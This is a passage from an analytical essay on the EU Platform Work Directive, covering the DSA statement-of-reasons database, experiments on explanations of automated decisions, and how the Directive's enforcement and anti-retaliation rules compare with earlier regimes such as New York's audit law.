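Both projects measured the effects of a pay rule without recovering the rule. Those measurements are enough to support a demand for higher pay, but a driver still can't predict what the next trip will pay. The participants were volunteers, and those with a grievance were probably more likely to join. Article 9's right to portable data would make such projects easier.

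### Ranking rules and billions of stated reasons

When the European Commission reviewed the Platform-to-Business Regulation in 2023, it found that many sellers did not know their rights and that platforms complied unevenly. There is little evidence on whether sellers who read the main ranking parameters achieved better rankings, which was presumably the purpose of the disclosure.

Content moderation is a much larger test of giving people individual reasons for decisions. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must tell users why they removed a post or suspended an account, and all but the smallest platforms must also send a copy of each explanation, without personal data, to a public EU database. The database opened in September 2023 and soon held billions of entries.

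Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci examined 353 million entries that eight large social networks submitted in the first 100 days. They compared the entries with the platforms' own transparency reports and found inconsistencies, most of them at X. Rishabh Kaushal and colleagues studied entries from November 2023 and found that platforms nearly always cited their own terms of service rather than a law. Many entries also used broad categories that would tell a user very little about what was wrong with a particular post.

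A courier platform could likewise fill in its suspension letters by choosing "breach of terms" from a menu. The database at least lets researchers see the pattern, because it collects reasons across all users in one place. The Directive creates no similar database for couriers.

In a study of 32 million Reddit posts, Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert (2019) found that users who received an explanation for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed. Moderators choose when to explain, so part of the difference may reflect the kinds of users and posts involved.

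### Experiments on explanations

Most experiments measure whether people find a decision fair, which is easier than measuring whether they can contest it. Perceived fairness is a risky measure of success because a company could satisfy people with a letter that explains nothing. Malin Eiband and colleagues (2019) gave some users of a nutrition app explanations with no real information, and these users trusted the app about as much as those who received genuine explanations.

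A 2009 review by Donald Truxillo and colleagues combined 26 samples and found that explaining a selection procedure to job applicants made them see it as fairer and improved their motivation during tests. Most of those explanations concerned ordinary tests and interviews rather than AI. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2019) tested understanding more directly, using a program that assessed university applications. People understood the program better when they could change an applicant's details and watch the result, but they did not trust it more. An employer could offer applicants the same tool, but it would also make the rule easier for them to game.

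Studies of lending found similar results. Jakob Schoeffer, Niklas Kuehl and Yvette Machowski (2022) varied how much they told participants about an automated loan decision. Participants who were told more felt better informed, and participants asked for advice they could act on. But they were judging someone else's application. The credit-score experiment by Homonoff and colleagues is better evidence that information changes outcomes, because its participants were real borrowers who then made fewer late payments.

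Experiments with platform workers are scarce. Perhaps the closest is a study of suspended Facebook accounts by Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios (2020), which compared several ways of appealing. None of them made the process seem fairer than having no appeal. Couriers might react differently if appeals regularly restored their accounts. Nobody seems to have tested whether a precise suspension letter leads to more successful appeals than a vague one, though a platform could do so cheaply.

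### Enforcement under the Directive

The data-protection authorities that supervise Articles 7 to 11 can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as under the GDPR. Article 24 also requires them to cooperate with labour inspectorates and other national authorities where relevant.

That limit already applied to Foodinho and Uber. Foodinho's second fine was at most a quarter of the maximum, and Uber's 2026 fine came about six years after the drivers complained. Inspecting software takes expert staff, but the Directive does not require member states to hire any.

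If a platform's two-yearly evaluation under Article 10(1) shows a high risk of discrimination or an infringement of someone's rights, Article 10(3) requires the platform to take the necessary steps, which can include changing or abandoning the system. New York's law has no such requirement, but it does require an independent auditor and a specific calculation. The Directive lets the platform evaluate itself and choose its own measure.

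The calculation would also be harder for a European platform. An auditor needs to know which group each person belongs to, but Article 7 forbids platforms from using automated systems to infer riders' ethnic origin or migration status. Representatives could instead run a voluntary, anonymous survey and compare suspension rates, but this would work poorly if suspended riders were no longer there to answer.

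Articles 22 and 23 protect people who complain. A platform must not close a courier's account because she used her rights under the Directive. If she believes it did, she can demand written grounds, and if she shows a court facts that suggest retaliation, the platform generally has to prove it had another reason. Article 22 also prohibits lesser forms of retaliation but does not shift the burden of proof in the same way. A courier who gets fewer offers after complaining would therefore have a harder time proving retaliation than one who loses her account, even though a dispatch program makes the milder punishment easier to hide.

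| Failure under earlier rules | What the Directive changes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New York employers could decide that a tool mattered too little to count | Covers tools that only support a decision | A company can deny that it is a platform |
| Outsiders couldn't interpret a missing notice | A missing notice is a breach, because every platform covered uses automated systems by definition | No public register of notices |
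| A bad audit had no consequences | The platform must act on a high risk of discrimination | The platform assesses the risk itself |
| Foodinho issued incomplete and inaccurate notices | Representatives receive the detailed version and can question it | Only an inspection can show whether it matches the software |
| Regulators acted slowly or overlooked problems | Data-protection and labour authorities must cooperate | No deadlines or minimum staffing |

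The second row matters most to anyone who wants to copy the Directive for hiring. A courier can report a platform that sends her no notice because she knows that software manages her, but an applicant for a supermarket job doesn't know whether software screened her CV. Employers could remove that doubt by stating in every job advertisement whether they use such software.
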